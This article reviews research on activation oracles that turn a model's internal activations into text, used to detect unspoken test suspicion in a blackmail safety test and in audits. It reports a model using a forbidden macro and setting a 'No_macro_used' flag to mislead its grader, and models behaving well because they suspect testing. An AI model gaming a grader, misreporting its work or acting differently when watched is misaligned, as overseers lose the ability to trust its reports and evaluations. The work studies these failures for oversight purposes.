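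The wording of a question can also affect an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rephrasing a question moved scores by about 10% in either direction. Asking why the assistant had given an answer could lead to a different result from asking whether it had acted out of ethical concern. When they asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated explanation about making a brand name memorable. Some oracles that had been trained heavily to recover earlier text ignored the question and tried to reproduce that text instead. The researchers think their narrow set of training questions made these problems worse.

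*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports much the same experience. Such problems can occur even when an oracle scores well. The cycle-consistent oracles were very good at picking out the right activation, and an auditor could have learned from their descriptions that the model was doing arithmetic. But the numbers in those descriptions had little to do with the answer, so the auditor would have learned nothing about whether the model knew the right answer and wrote a wrong one.

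### Unspoken suspicion of a test in Claude Opus 4.6

Developers have used NLAs on models with no planted secret. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no hint that it suspected a test. But an NLA description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

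If the model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, developers can't learn from the test how it would behave otherwise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore measured how often the model seemed to think it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, had the NLA describe each one, and used an AI grader to check the descriptions for references to a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one description contained such a reference. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the AI grader agreed with them on 97%.

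| Transcripts | Share flagged |
| --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% |
| Users of claude.ai who allowed training on their data | under 1% |

Both internal transcripts that account for the 4% were conversations about designing evaluations. The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

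Flagging a transcript when even one of its 50 descriptions is flagged makes false alarms more likely. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and these errors were independent, the rule would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The low rate for claude.ai users suggests that errors are rarer than that in ordinary conversations, but they could be more common in transcripts that look like tests.

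### How the researchers corroborated it

Nobody can observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers could only change things that should affect that belief and check whether the NLA's measurements changed accordingly.

The table compares tests with real use. For a second comparison, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

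Text inversion could explain both results. A reporter that recovered a formal chemistry question from the activation could identify it as an exam question by itself. It would do so less often after the rewrite, regardless of how Opus 4.6 interpreted the question. On SWE-bench, some descriptions included the benchmark's name. The researchers tried to make the grader ignore descriptions that only mention an exam-like format, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

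In their remaining check, the researchers computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without this statement. Adding this difference to the activations at every layer raised the share of flagged transcripts on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the share. The increase isn't surprising, because the activations that the NLA reads presumably contain the added difference. The decrease is better evidence, since it suggests that the activations already contained something related to testing. In a separate set of nine alignment evaluations, six had almost no flagged transcripts to begin with. On the other three, the share fell steadily as the researchers subtracted more.

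Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect suspicion that a model doesn't express. They don't claim that the percentages are accurate, and recommend using them only to compare evaluations or conditions. This caution is justified, because in the blackmail test the model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. Most of the 50 random tokens fell outside the few sentences where the model had written about a test, but even tokens right next to those sentences had descriptions that didn't mention a test. So an NLA's failure to detect suspicion is not good evidence that the model has none.

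An auditor could also ask the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation. The researchers prefer the NLA because the model might lie, or the question might prompt it to work out something it hadn't noticed at the time. They accept that a linear probe could avoid both problems too, and it would need far less compute.

### From audits to production monitors

Anthropic also used NLAs in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview before the model's release. In one training task, the model used a macro although the instructions forbade it, and set a variable in the script called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA descriptions contained reasoning about a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it, but none of this appeared in the model's own output. A careful reader might have guessed this from the contradiction in the script, so the descriptions mainly contributed a hypothesis about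 the motive. The odd-number experiment with Opus 4.6 followed up on that hypothesis in a simpler setting.

In the audit, researchers also used NLAs to investigate where some behaviours came from. Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that an answer was 24 but kept writing 48, with growing signs of frustration. The researchers suspected that it had memorised maths problems with wrong answers. The NLA descriptions helped them trace the behaviour to the model's training data, as they had with the replies in Russian.

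Monitoring a model in everyday use differs from auditing it because the tool has to run on a huge number of conversations and nobody can follow up every alarm. In May 2026, Anthropic still considered NLAs too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

By December, the company's interpretability team had moved much of its effort to safety work that could prove useful within 6 to 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says one reason is the decline of other kinds of monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigations of real incidents, such as models attacking outside computer systems, also often depend on knowing what a model was representing when it acted.

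Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that turn activations into text, according to Lindsey. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.
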